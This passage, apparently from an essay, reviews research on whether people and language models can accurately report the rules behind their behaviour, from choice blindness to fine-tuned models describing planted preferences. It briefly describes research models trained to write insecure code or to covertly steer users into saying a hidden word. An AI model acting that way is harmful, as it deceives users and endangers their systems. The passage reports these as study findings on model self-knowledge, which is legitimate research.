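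The same 1981 article argues that participants may have picked up on what the experimenters seemed to expect. In one of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, students watched a film while a power saw ran in the hall outside. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film. The experimenter then apologised for the noise, which was a fairly strong hint that it mattered. When asked whether it had influenced them, 55% of the students said it had lowered at least one rating. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that such pressures could explain some of their results, and that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

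They also admitted to choosing situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their studies cannot show how often people are wrong in everyday life. They chose badly, since most of the influences they expected to matter had no effect, and many they expected to have no effect did matter. Though both were specialists in the subject, they were no better at predicting the causes of behaviour than their participants were at reporting them.

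### Thinking aloud

Each reader saw the applicant's file either with or without the coffee incident. To say what difference the incident made, a reader would have had to remember a comparison she never made. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, raised this objection to many of the studies Nisbett and Wilson cited. They argued that psychologists had lumped together several ways of asking people about their thoughts, and that some are much better than others.

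Their theory starts from short-term memory, which holds perhaps four items at a time. People can report what they are attending to while it is there. Afterwards, they can report only what they stored in long-term memory and can retrieve. They cannot report what they never attended to, and if someone presses them, they will infer an answer. When people multiply 17 by 45 in their heads, they may be able to report 315 and 765, but not how they knew that 7 times 5 is 35.

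Ericsson and Simon therefore thought it best for people to talk while they work. They made separate predictions for three ways of doing so:

- If the thoughts are already in words, saying them aloud should neither slow people down nor change how they think.
- If people have to put images or other non-verbal thoughts into words, they may work more slowly and leave things out, but the course of their thinking should stay largely the same.
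- If people have to explain themselves, give reasons or watch for one particular kind of thought, they have to produce information that they would not otherwise have attended to, and this may change how they think.

Experiments mostly supported these predictions. In one, 40 people thought aloud while they learned to discriminate between pairs of letters that varied in features such as size and colour, and 20 others worked silently. Both groups solved about the same number of problems, but those who thought aloud took about 50% longer. Asking for reasons had a bigger effect. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, people who had to give a reason for every move found shorter solutions and later did better on a harder version. Having to give reasons changed how they thought, even if the reasons described that thinking accurately.

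Reports given after a task can also be trustworthy, but the conditions are stricter. The person must have attended to the information during the task. The question should come immediately afterwards, before other thoughts replace that information. It should ask what the person remembers of that particular occasion, without suggesting an answer. "Did you use X as a subgoal?" is a poor question because someone could say yes without remembering anything. An unprompted mention of X is much better evidence. Questions about how someone usually does a task, or what they would have done in other circumstances, encourage people to theorise.

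Many of Nisbett and Wilson's examples fail these conditions. In a 1966 experiment, people took a series of electric shocks after swallowing a dummy pill that they were told would cause palpitations and trembling. They tolerated four times as much current as people who could blame these symptoms only on the shocks. The experimenter told each person in the first group that he had taken more shock than average and asked why he thought he had. A typical answer was that he had built radios as a boy and perhaps got used to it. Ericsson and Simon remarked that such a question doesn't make clear that the experimenter wants a memory at all.

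They also reread Maier's experiment. People who said the pendulum solution had come to them in a single step did not remember the hint, but everyone who described more than one step mentioned it. Perhaps the first group noticed the moving cord but forgot it as soon as it had prompted the solution. That would explain why they left it out, but not why people credited the useless twirling weight. They must have inferred that it had helped. Both sides therefore agree that people often infer their reasons, but disagree about how often a better question, asked sooner, would have led people to remember them instead.

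People's reports can match their behaviour very closely under the right conditions. In a card-sorting experiment by Don Dulany and Daniel O'Connell, people stated a rule on each trial, and on all but 11 of 34,408 trials they put the card where they had said they would. But even good reports are incomplete. As people practise a task, its steps become automatic and stop passing through short-term memory, so an expert may have less to report than a beginner. If a step is missing from someone's account, that is no evidence that it did not happen.

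### Learning a grammar without being able to state it

Experimenters cannot observe all the years in which native speakers learn their grammar. In 1967, the psychologist Arthur Reber created a small-scale version of the process in the laboratory. He generated strings of letters from a diagram of permitted sequences and had people memorise some of them, without mentioning any rules. He then told them that the strings followed rules and asked them to judge whether new strings did too. They got about 79% right, where guessing would have given 50%, but could not say what the rules were. Reber called this implicit learning.

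In 1994, the psychologists David Shanks and Mark St. John argued that most such experiments had failed to show that the learning was unconscious. They said a test of awareness must cover the knowledge that people actually used and be sensitive enough to detect everything relevant that they consciously know. Asking people to describe the rules may do neither. Reber's participants could have sorted the strings without knowing his diagram if they had noticed, for example, that some pairs of letters were common and others never occurred. In 1984, Dulany and two colleagues had people mark the letters that made each string acceptable or unacceptable. These marks were enough to account for how well people sorted the strings. The participants seem to have had many small, imperfect rules that they could point to when asked.

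Ericsson and Simon had made a similar point about older experiments on concepts. In a 1932 study, 20% to 25% of the descriptions by people who had learned a concept were defective, usually because they were too broad. Yet almost all the people who failed to describe a concept could draw two correct examples of it. They might have relied on remembered examples and had no rule to describe.

A better way to test whether a description is complete is to have someone use it. In the 1970s, Wilson had people write down their rule while learning a concept, and then sort a set of test items. A week later, they sorted the items again using only what they had written. Strangers also sorted the items from these descriptions. The writers' second sorts agreed more closely with the strangers' sorts than with their own first ones. All the sorts were fairly similar, but the writers had evidently known something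 when they first sorted the items that they did not write down.

Shanks and St. John's objection also applies to native speakers. If a speaker cannot state the linguist's rule for *wanna*, the linguist may have the wrong rule. But speakers rarely come up with any rule that works, even after a lifetime with their language, whereas laboratory participants have usually spent an hour or so with a few dozen strings.

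### Reasons for the wrong face

In most of these studies, researchers had to estimate what had caused a person's answer. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues found a way to get explanations that had to be wrong in at least one respect. They showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive, then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On some trials, they used sleight of hand to give the person the other photograph instead.

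Most people did not notice and explained a choice they had not made. Some gave reasons that fitted only the new face, such as earrings that the woman they had picked was not wearing. Johansson and Hall named the effect choice blindness. Such explanations are confabulations, meaning sincere but invented accounts of one's own behaviour. *People confabulate with high confidence when their decisions are supported by weak internal variables* notes that researchers have since found the effect in economic decisions, political preferences and moral judgements. Vogel found in a doctoral thesis at Lund University that people still miss false feedback even when told to look for it, so participants are not just being polite about an obvious trick.

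Johansson and colleagues then compared the wording of reasons for swapped and unswapped photographs, and found very few differences. This suggests that nobody can spot a confabulation by reading it. It doesn't show that people make up their ordinary reasons too, because in both cases people were holding a photograph when they answered, and it would have been natural to describe the face in front of them. They might do that even if they remembered their real reasons well.

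Claire Petitmengin and her colleagues repeated the experiment in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings* (2013), but had an expert interviewer help participants describe how they had made some of their choices. They put the usual rate of missed swaps at 79.6%, but with this help participants missed only 20%. They concluded that people are usually unaware of how they decide but can become aware of it with the right mental effort.

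The change in detection is large, but it is not direct evidence for that conclusion. To detect a swap, people need to remember which face they chose, but they don't need to know why. An interview that makes them dwell on the choice could help them remember the face without correcting their mistaken theory about their reasons. The experiment does show that the usual rate of missed swaps depends heavily on how much attention people have given to their choice.

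### Homes and films

The most favourable evidence for self-knowledge comes from a task that showed people everything that might matter to their choices. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films. A table described each option on nine attributes, which for homes included size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The participants then rated how much each attribute had mattered to them.

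The researchers worked out from the choices how much each attribute had really mattered. In the standard model, a person scores each option by multiplying its attributes by weights and adding up the results:

value = (weight of size × size) + (weight of kitchen × kitchen quality) + ...

Suppose someone gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen 0.20, and ignores everything else. A home that scores 1 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen is worth 0.79 to her. One that scores 0.5 for size and 1 for its kitchen is worth 0.575, so she chooses the first. From 100 choices, a computer can find the weights that best predict them. Morris and colleagues also allowed for people who take shortcuts, such as deciding on a single attribute, treating all the attributes they care about as equally important, or noting only which option is better on each. Only 40% of the participants used the full calculation,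 which earlier studies had assumed everyone used.

The weights people reported had an average correlation with the calculated weights of 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another and 0.57 for films. Excluding people who had used only one attribute, which is easy to report, the figures were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. People were less accurate about their method, with between 35% and 47% correctly reporting which shortcuts they had and had not used, compared with 17% by chance. Morris and colleagues had also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the results for homes. The scientists were almost exactly right about the method, but for the weights they predicted an average correlation of only 0.44, and only three of them predicted 0.80 or higher.

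Because the researchers controlled the attributes, the calculated weights measure how much each attribute influenced people's choices. The reports were therefore accurate and, for what they covered, faithful. To test whether people had privileged access, Morris and colleagues paired each new participant, or observer, with an original one. Each observer saw all of the original participant's choices and earned more money for identifying that person's weights more accurately. The observers did fairly well, but their average correlation was 0.17 lower than the original participants' for homes and 0.25 lower for films.

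This was a harder test than Nisbett and Wilson's, whose observers had only a general description of the situation. It also compared individuals, so averaging could not hide people's knowledge of their own unusual preferences. The participants may still have had an advantage that involved no introspection. A woman who has lived in cramped flats for years may know that she cares about space, and could report this without noticing anything about her last 100 choices. Morris and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gap, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they resembled the person they were judging. A better test would be to change someone's weights unpredictably and see whether she notices. This is easier with language models, which researchers can train to use particular weights, as in *Self-Interpretability*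 (2025).

The task made self-knowledge easier in several ways. The table named every possible influence, people had to wait seven seconds before each choice, and the instructions told them to pay attention to how they were choosing. People do not always do as well on similar tasks. Farber (2026), a student thesis on food choices, found that only 12.9% of 471 people correctly named the most influential of nine attributes, barely above the 11.1% expected from guessing. But each person made only 27 choices, and Morris and colleagues had found in simulations that they needed as many as 100 to measure one person's weights. Some of Farber's participants may therefore have named the right attribute but been counted as wrong because their weights were measured inaccurately.

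### Which reports tend to be right

People are fairly reliable about what was in their minds a moment ago, such as what they were looking at, how they felt, what they planned to do or what number they had reached in a sum. Ericsson and Simon accepted this, and so did Nisbett and Wilson, who mention an acquaintance who claimed to know exactly how he had remembered his mother's maiden name. He said he had first thought of his uncle's surname. He was probably right about that step, but he couldn't say how he had remembered his uncle's surname.

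Explanations of *why* people did something are more likely to be wrong. Nisbett and Wilson expected them to be right when the real influence comes easily to mind and seems a plausible cause, and when there are few other plausible candidates. The attributes in Morris's tables fit the first two conditions well. So do rules that people have learned explicitly and get regular feedback on. A mechanic can probably say which signs led him to blame the ignition, and stockbrokers and clinical psychologists have shown at least some knowledge of how they weigh evidence. In these cases a colleague might give the same explanation, so its accuracy does not show that the person has special access to their own reasoning.

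People are worst at explaining their behaviour when its causes seem too trivial or odd to matter. Such causes include the order in which they saw things, someone's tone of voice and things that did not happen, such as a greeting that never came. Insomniacs tend to blame stress or anxiety and overlook an overheated bedroom. In experiments by Bibb Latané and John Darley, people were less likely to help someone in distress when others were present. Participants persistently denied that the others had influenced them, although the researchers asked in every way they could think of.

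People's confidence in an explanation is a poor guide to whether it is right. Nisbett and Wilson predicted that people would feel surest when a cause was obvious and plausible, whether or not it had any effect. Morris and colleagues used questionnaires to measure how much participants reflected on themselves and how well they thought they understood themselves, but the scores did not predict who would be right about their own choices.

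## Does what a model says about grammar match the grammar it uses?

The sociolinguist William Labov had to overhear a man complaining about television to learn that the man used a construction he had denied using. Comparing stated and actual usage is much easier with a language model. Researchers can give it a *metalinguistic prompt*, which is a question about language, such as which of two sentences is better English. They can also use *direct measurement*, which means looking up the probability the model assigns to each sentence without asking it anything.

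### One preference, measured twice

Take *The keys to the cabinet are on the desk* and the same sentence with *is*. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities that the model assigns to its words in turn. The products are tiny, so researchers add up logarithms instead. Here is an invented example with natural logarithms:

| Verb | *The keys to the cabinet* | The verb itself | *on the desk* | Total |
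|---|---|---|---|---|
| *are* | −18.0 | −1.6 (probability 0.20) | −7.0 | −26.6 |
| *is* | −18.0 | −3.0 (probability 0.05) | −7.2 | −28.2 |

The direct preference is the difference between the totals, −26.6 − (−28.2) = 1.6. The positive value means the model assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability, about five times that of the other.

To measure the prompted preference, researchers number the two sentences, ask which is better English and end the prompt with "My answer is". They then look up the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the next token. Models often lean towards one number whatever the sentences are, so the researchers ask again with the sentences swapped:

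| Position of the grammatical sentence | Probability of "1" | Probability of "2" | Preference for the grammatical sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.70 | 0.20 | log(0.70 / 0.20) = 1.25 |
| Second | 0.50 | 0.40 | log(0.40 / 0.50) = −0.22 |

The prompted preference is the average of the last column, (1.25 − 0.22) / 2, or about 0.5. When the grammatical sentence comes second, this model picks the wrong one because it is biased towards answering "1". This bias raises the first figure and lowers the second, so it cancels out in the average.

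The figures 1.6 and 0.5 are on different scales, so the difference between them is not meaningful. The relevant questions are whether they have the same sign and whether, across many pairs, stronger direct preferences go with stronger prompted ones.

*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) introduced this comparison when linguists were drawing broad conclusions from prompts alone. Roni Katzir, for example, had asked ChatGPT to compare two English sentences, and argued that language models are poor theories of human linguistic cognition. But a wrong answer may mean either that the model lacks the grammar or that it has the grammar and fails to report it. For instance, a model that had never seen the word "grammatical" could write perfect English and still answer incorrectly.

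Hu and Levy tested six models from Google and OpenAI on four tasks, which ranged from predicting the last word of a sentence to choosing the better of two sentences. Word prediction gives the clearest comparison. A model that could report its own predictions perfectly would produce the same probabilities whether it was asked what word is most likely to follow *The keys to the cabinet* or given those words to continue, but the models' probabilities differed between the two methods. Direct measurement nearly always gave results at least as good as prompting did, and the results differed more as the questions became less like plain word prediction.

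Hu and Levy suggested that a model's probabilities could count as its competence and its answers as its performance, Chomsky's terms for what speakers know and what they manage to do with it. Katzir had argued that models have no such gap, because a speaker who makes an error can correct it with more time and a model cannot. The reply was that models often correct their errors if the prompt includes examples or lets them write out their reasoning first.

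### Twenty-one models and their near-twins

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, repeated the comparison on 21 open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. They used 670 minimal pairs from BLiMP, a standard collection that covers 67 kinds of grammatical contrast. Another 378 pairs, each differing by one word, came from *Linguistic Inquiry*, the journal whose published judgements mostly held up when laypeople rated the sentences. They worded the question in eight ways. In some versions they asked which sentence was more grammatical or acceptable, in some they asked about one sentence at a time, and in some they asked which sentence the model itself was more likely to produce, but they never asked for a rule.

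Every model beat chance with both methods. Models below 70 billion parameters did better by direct measurement, but larger ones did better when prompted, so the advantage that Hu and Levy found for direct measurement does not extend to large models. Yet the two methods often picked different sentences. Song and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, a score that allows for agreement by chance:

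kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Plain agreement would be misleading because two methods that are usually right will usually agree. If each picked the grammatical sentence in 850 of 1,000 pairs and their mistakes were unrelated, they would still agree on about 745 pairs. The study found a kappa of around 0.25, which would raise that to about 809. Of the 150 pairs that direct measurement got wrong, the prompt would get about 95 right. A model's answers are therefore good evidence about English grammar but much weaker evidence about the model's own probabilities.

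The answers might still match the model's own probabilities better than they match another model's. This could be a sign of privileged access, but it could also happen because the same training data shaped both the answers and the probabilities. A model trained mostly on British newspapers would give *the team are winning* a higher probability than one trained mostly on American newspapers, and it would also be more likely to call the sentence good English. Its answers would match its own probabilities better than they match the American model's, even if its probabilities played no part in producing the answers.

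The OLMo family includes models trained on the same data in a different order, so they should have picked up the same habits. If one model's answers about grammar fit its own probabilities better than they fit another's, the training data cannot be the reason.

Song and colleagues found no such advantage. They focused on 294 pairs hard enough for the models to disagree about. On these, the correlation between a model's prompted preferences and its own direct preferences never exceeded 0.25. Among the OLMo models, it was no higher than the correlation with a sibling model's direct preferences.

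The twins may be too alike for this to be a sensitive test. The correlation between their direct preferences was not significantly below the perfect correlation a model has with itself. A model with access to its own probabilities would therefore describe its twin's almost equally well. Comparisons with less similar models make an advantage easier to detect, but they require researchers to estimate how much similarity alone would contribute. When Song and colleagues made this estimate, models matched themselves slightly less well than the trend across other pairs predicted. The estimate assumes a straight-line relationship, which may not hold for a model paired with itself. Together, the two comparisons are good evidence against a large advantage but weak evidence against a small one. All 21 models date from 2024, and the study does not show whether larger or closed models would do better.

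### Is probability the right standard?

If a sentence's probability is a poor guide to the grammar a model uses, then a model whose answers about grammar disagree with its probabilities may still be reporting its grammar correctly. Chomsky argued in 1957 that probability and grammar are different. *Colorless green ideas sleep furiously* was very improbable when he made it up, but it is grammatical, unlike the same words in reverse order. Ungrammatical sentences can also be probable. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, give the example *The key to the cabinets are on the table*. People often make this mistake, so the sentence is almost certainly more probable than a long, correct one about a key too rusty to fit its keyhole.

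Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain when probability is still informative. They assume that a speaker starts with a message and usually expresses it grammatically, but occasionally slips. With a few simplifying assumptions, this gives:

log P(grammatical sentence) ≈ log P(message)
log P(ungrammatical sentence) ≈ log P(message) + log P(slip)

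Minimal pairs work when both sentences express the same message, because comparing their probabilities then cancels out the likelihood of the message and leaves only the effect of the grammatical error. If the messages differ, the grammatical sentence can get a lower probability because its message is less likely. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, gives the ungrammatical *The moon emerge* a higher probability than *The moons emerge*, presumably because people on Earth rarely have reason to mention several moons.

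It follows that no cut-off probability will cleanly separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Hu and colleagues confirmed this on five English collections with GPT-2 and a much larger Llama model. When they compared a random grammatical sentence with a random ungrammatical one, the grammatical one scored higher at most 75% of the time, even after correcting for length and word frequency. The same models got about 80% of matched pairs right. Evelina Leivada and her colleagues consider the poor separation a reason to distrust the method, because people can judge a sentence on its own. On the account above, we should expect poor separation even from a model that has learned the grammar well.

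Song and colleagues did use matched pairs, but changing even one word can alter the message or replace a common word with a rare one. Some of the disagreement they found could therefore come from word frequency. That can't explain all of their results, because agreement was low across prompts, including those that asked about probability itself by asking which sentence the model was more likely to produce. A second experiment left grammar out and asked which of two words was more likely to come next, such as *marriage* or *fielder* after "Van Gogh surprised everyone by declaring his love to her and proposing". The model's own probabilities are by definition the right standard for this kind of question. The researchers used 1,000 items each from Wikipedia, recent news, nonsense sentences and random strings of words, and again found that models had no advantage in predicting themselves. Doubts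 about using probability to measure grammar therefore weaken the claim that models misreport their grammar, but have little bearing on whether they have privileged access to their own predictions.

### Looking for grammar in the activations

A model's output probabilities reflect both grammar and other things, but the two might be separate further inside the model. Researchers look for separate information about grammar with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to identify one property from a model's activations.

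Wang and colleagues took 50,000 ordinary sentences and spoiled a copy of each by inserting, deleting or shuffling a few words, producing strings such as *It was of you to make jolly up your mind to come*. They trained a probe to tell the originals from the spoiled copies using the activations at the last token, then tested it on sentences from linguistics, where the errors are far subtler. In six models, the probe separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than string probability did, and it could score a sentence without comparing it to another. String probability did better than the probe when both sentences in a pair were grammatical but one was implausible, such as an archer releasing an interview rather than an arrow. These results indicate that the probe had not simply learned to read probability, as do the modest correlations between the two scores, which ranged from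 0.09 to 0.47.

The probe was trained only on English sentences, but it worked to some extent in other languages. With one Gemma model, the probe scored a grammatical Swedish sentence higher than an ungrammatical one 83% of the time, compared with 66% for string probability.

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, used an even simpler probe on 25 models. They averaged the activations for a set of grammatical sentences, did the same for ungrammatical ones, and subtracted:

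θ = average(grammatical) − average(ungrammatical)

The result is a direction, θ, in the space of activations. The probe classes a new sentence as grammatical if its activations, measured from the overall average, point more towards θ than away from it. A probe this simple can hardly compute whether a sentence is grammatical by itself, so if it classifies sentences correctly, the information was probably already in the activations.

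To test whether the probe was detecting probability instead of grammaticality, Li and Kim trained it on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. A probe that relied on probability would have learned to classify improbable sentences as grammatical, and would have failed on new sentences. Average accuracy fell by no more than 3.2 percentage points in any model. Testing on sentences that were all implausible lowered accuracy by about one point on average. Probes trained on a single construction, such as agreement between subject and verb, succeeded on 56% of the constructions they were tested on, but on only 11% of the tests for properties such as truth or vividness. The signal also appeared at the word that made the sentence ungrammatical. In *These dogs likes to jump*, it would appear at *likes* and not at *dogs*, where the sentence could still be grammatical.

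The signal is fairly faint. In the five models where it was strongest, successful probes classified about 67% of English sentences correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Its origin is also unclear. Training text contains language lessons and linguistics papers that mark bad sentences with an asterisk, so a model might develop the signal partly because it helps to predict text about grammar. Li and Kim avoided chatbots for this reason, but they could not remove such text from the models' original training.

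A bigger gap is that the model may never use the information a probe finds in its activations. Li and Kim acknowledge that they do not know how a model sorts sentences to one side or the other, and that they have not causally linked their direction to the model's handling of sentence structure. In Quine's terms, they have evidence that something inside the model encodes grammaticality, but not yet that it guides what the model writes. The direction also responds to many unrelated errors, so it is more like a speaker's impression that a sentence sounds bad than the rule that makes it bad.

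### Davies's conditions for tacit knowledge

In 1990, the philosopher Martin Davies proposed conditions for saying that a network tacitly knows a rule. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can meet a slightly relaxed version of these conditions. By "tacit" she means that an observer cannot simply read the rule off the network. This definition leaves open whether the model could state the rule.

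Her example is a small network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin". Davies's conditions apply to it as follows:

- *Semantic description.* The inputs and outputs must represent something. Sentences about the Eiffel Tower do.
- *Causal systematicity.* Cases that follow the same pattern must have a common cause inside the network. A single mechanism should be at work whenever the network places the Eiffel Tower in Paris, however the sentence is worded.
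- *Syntactic structure.* Inputs of the same kind must share some internal property that sends them to that mechanism. (Davies's "syntactic" refers to the physical form of the input, not to grammar.)

The second condition offers an answer to Quine, who doubted that anyone could tell which of two equally good sets of rules was guiding a speaker. A network that had memorised every sentence separately could give the same answers as one with a common mechanism. But altering the common mechanism should change all the answers about the Eiffel Tower, while altering one memorised sentence should change only the answer that depends on it.

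Davies himself thought that neural networks of this kind fail the third condition. Such a network represents *coffee* as a pattern of activity across many units, and the pattern in *drinking coffee* differs from the one in *a cup of coffee*, so no single property is common to all the inputs about coffee. Budding replies that the patterns need not be identical. Language models turn words into lists of numbers that are close together when the words have similar meanings, and she thinks closeness is enough if it leads to the same processing. This is a reasonable change, since the condition's only purpose is to get similar inputs to the same mechanism. But it makes the argument depend on evidence that such a mechanism exists.

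Budding finds evidence for a common mechanism in a 2022 study by Kevin Meng and colleagues. They traced which activations mattered most when a model recalled a fact, then edited the model's parameters near those activations, for example so that it would place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model's answers to paraphrases of the question usually changed too, while its answers about other things mostly stayed the same. This is roughly what we would expect if a common mechanism produced the answers to the different phrasings.

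However, Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that edits elsewhere in the network worked about as well as edits where tracing had located the fact. Budding accepts that tracing may miss the common mechanism, which could be spread over several layers. But if researchers can change where a model places the Eiffel Tower by editing a part of the network that did not store its location, they may have installed a common mechanism that the original model lacked. The changed answers to paraphrased prompts would then be evidence about the edited model and not about the original.

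Her evidence also concerns facts, whereas a test for grammar must target a particular rule. Researchers already steer models by adding directions like Li and Kim's to their activations. They could look for a direction specific to subject–verb agreement and remove it while the model writes. If the model then wrote *the keys is* and *the dogs likes* in all kinds of sentences but kept its word order, that would be much better evidence of a common mechanism for agreement than a probe can give.

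## Can a model state a rule that it was trained to follow?

Nobody knows exactly which rules a language model uses for English grammar. When its answers about grammar disagree with its behaviour, the answers may be wrong, or researchers may have misunderstood the behaviour. Researchers can avoid this problem by making up a rule, fine-tuning a model on examples that fit the rule but never mention it, and checking that the model follows it on new examples. Then they ask the model what it is doing. Reber did much the same with people and his strings of letters.

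Planting a rule also makes it harder for a model to succeed by reciting. A model can repeat the rule for English plurals from grammar books, but no book describes one particular copy's preference for noisy washing machines. If the copy reports that preference, it either learned this from the fine-tuning or guessed correctly.

### Rules about words

*Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024) reports an early test using simple rules such as "contains the word *lizard*" or "contains a digit". The researchers showed GPT-3 strings of five words labelled true or false, and fine-tuned it to label new ones. Some strings were traps for a model that had learned a slightly different rule. For example, a string containing *parisian* would catch a model that was looking for the letters of *paris* rather than the word. GPT-3 learned to label over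 90% of strings correctly for each of ten rules, traps included. But when asked to state the rules, it got all ten wrong every time, even though any statement that described its behaviour would have counted as correct.

GPT-3 had labelled examples in its prompt when it answered, so it could have worked out the rule from them, but it failed at that too. It may have been bad at putting patterns into words. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4 stated the rule correctly about 72% of the time for the three kinds of rule it applied best, compared with 7% for GPT-3 in the same test. But GPT-4 also had the examples in its prompt, so its success does not show that it knew how it had labelled them. Sherburn and colleagues accept that a correct statement might just be a likely continuation of the text.

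They also faced Kripke's problem. A model that labels every string correctly might be looking for "*lizard* or *zyrpluk*", where *zyrpluk* is a word that never appears. They thought this unlikely, and settled for showing that the model's behaviour matched the intended rule as closely as feasible.

### A subtraction that nobody mentioned

The models in *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* (2026) had to learn a rule with a hidden step. The study used two fairly small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b, and trained them to answer at once, without writing out any reasoning. One of its four tasks gave them two tables and a pair of Greek letters, and asked for a colour. Here is an invented example:

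| Letter | Number |
|---|---|
| α | 14 |
| β | 5 |
| γ | 8 |
| δ | 2 |

| Number | Colour |
|---|---|
| 3 | red |
| 6 | blue |
| 9 | green |
| 12 | yellow |

For the pair β and α, the answer is green:

1. Look up β in the first table, which gives 5.
2. Look up α, which gives 14.
3. Subtract the smaller number from the larger, 14 − 5 = 9.
4. Look up 9 in the second table, which gives green.

The instructions never mentioned subtraction, so the models had to learn it from the correct answers. Memorising colours did not help, because both tables changed with every example. A model that gets the right colour from new tables almost certainly computes the difference in some form, so an explanation that omits the subtraction leaves out a real step.

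The models learned to give correct answers, but generally invented wrong reasons for them. In a version where the two numbers had to be added, a trained model often stated the rule correctly, but the researchers later found that it had guessed the rule about as often before training. Adding is an obvious thing to do with two numbers, so stating the rule correctly was no evidence that the model had learned anything about itself.

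This check serves the same purpose as Nisbett and Wilson's observers. The untrained copy has the same general knowledge as the trained one but no training on the task, so only the trained copy's advantage over it could reflect self-knowledge. The models could usually state the rule for the study's easiest task, putting numbers in increasing order, but this is weak evidence of self-knowledge because most people would guess that rule too. Sometimes the models said they had sorted the numbers alphabetically.

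Another task was a made-up game on a four-by-four board, where a piece can capture only when it moves from certain "hot" squares. The models learned to play but gave false rules, for example that the square between the two pieces had to be hot. Letting them write out their reasoning during training did not help them state the rules. They learned to win while writing incoherent reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b still said that it did not know the rules. The fourth task, chess puzzles, is weaker evidence, because long training on chess moves damaged the models' ability to say anything sensible about chess.

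As with Reber's participants, the models may sometimes have failed to state a general rule because they had learned only a collection of narrower habits. They often did notably worse when a task changed slightly, such as when they had to insert a new number into a sorted list. This explanation is less likely for the subtraction, which the researchers tested on new tables.

### Ingredients that a model cannot name

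Following a rule can make it hard to state. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. The training recipes used a substitute for each ingredient, such as olive oil for butter, and never mentioned a ban. Training raised the share of answers that avoided all five ingredients from 4% to about 90% on 100 new dishes.

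Agarwal then asked the model to list the ingredients it would use for each dish, followed by any that a traditional chef would use but it would avoid. It named an average of 0.16 of the five banned ingredients per dish. Few dishes traditionally contain all five, so even a model with perfect self-knowledge would score well below five. But the untrained model, which had no ban to report, named 0.48.

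The training seems to have taught the model to avoid writing the names of the banned ingredients, more than to avoid cooking with them. Agarwal also asked what a professional chef would put in a traditional version of each dish. The model named at least one banned ingredient 93% of the time before training, but only 36% afterwards. A model that avoids writing "butter" will struggle to name butter as something it avoids.

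Agarwal also reports that the model could predict its own recipes. Its answers about what it would personally use were right 87.8% of the time about whether an ingredient would appear, compared with 77.4% for a guess based on how often it used each one. If the model was following the ban, it could predict its behaviour but not explain it, like a speaker who can say *wugs* but not state the rule. However, it left garlic out of only 19% of the recipes behind this figure, and a model that avoids all five ingredients in 90% of its recipes must leave garlic out of at least 90%. The predictions may therefore come from a model, or a way of asking, for which the ban was not working.

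### Models that call themselves risk-seeking

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported the best-known successes. They trained models on choices such as one between a guaranteed sum and a 50% chance of a larger one, where the riskier option was always the right answer. Afterwards, the models described themselves as risk-seeking, although nothing in the training had described these choices as risky.

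In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) repeated this with Gemma 2 9B, a small open model. They asked questions such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?", and almost every answer was correct. They also trained a model to write insecure code, and 82% to 85% of its answers about its code were correct. In a third experiment, a model learned to steer a conversation so that the user would say a particular word, such as *ring*, without the model saying it first. When asked which word it wanted the user to say, or asked for a film title containing that word, the model was right 56% to 72% of the time.

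An answer of "risk" is weak evidence when the only alternative is "safety", so these figures need a comparison. Bozoukov and colleagues provide a rough one by reducing each kind of training to a single pattern that they could add to an ordinary model's activations. The pattern from the risk training produced correct answers about risk, but the pattern from the insecure-code training did so only about 11% of the time. The correct answers therefore depend on the particular training.

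Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation of how this happens in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. They trained Gemma 3 12B with an adapter, a small set of parameters added to a model whose own parameters stay fixed. They found that the adapter added nearly the same direction to the model's activations every time, even on an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. For a model trained to avoid risk, the words closest to this direction included *cautious* and *lowering*, along with words for reduction in Chinese, Japanese and Russian.

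On this account, the model already had a concept of caution, and training pushed its activations towards that concept at all times. The model's report is grounded to some extent, because the same internal change affects both its choices and what it says about itself. But the model may not be examining itself in any interesting sense. If everything it writes leans towards caution, it will also lean towards answering "safety" when asked what it prefers. A useful control is to ask about someone else, as Agarwal did with the chef. A model that has learned something about itself should call itself cautious without becoming more likely to call others cautious.

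### Preferences assigned at random

In *Self-Interpretability*, Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained models on preferences that are harder to describe than a preference for risk, which is one broad tendency with a familiar name. They invented 100 characters, each with a different kind of choice to make, such as Macbeth choosing a condo. Every option had five attributes, and for each character a computer gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and a smaller version, GPT-4o-mini, on 50 choices per character. The examples showed which option the character would choose, but never the weights.

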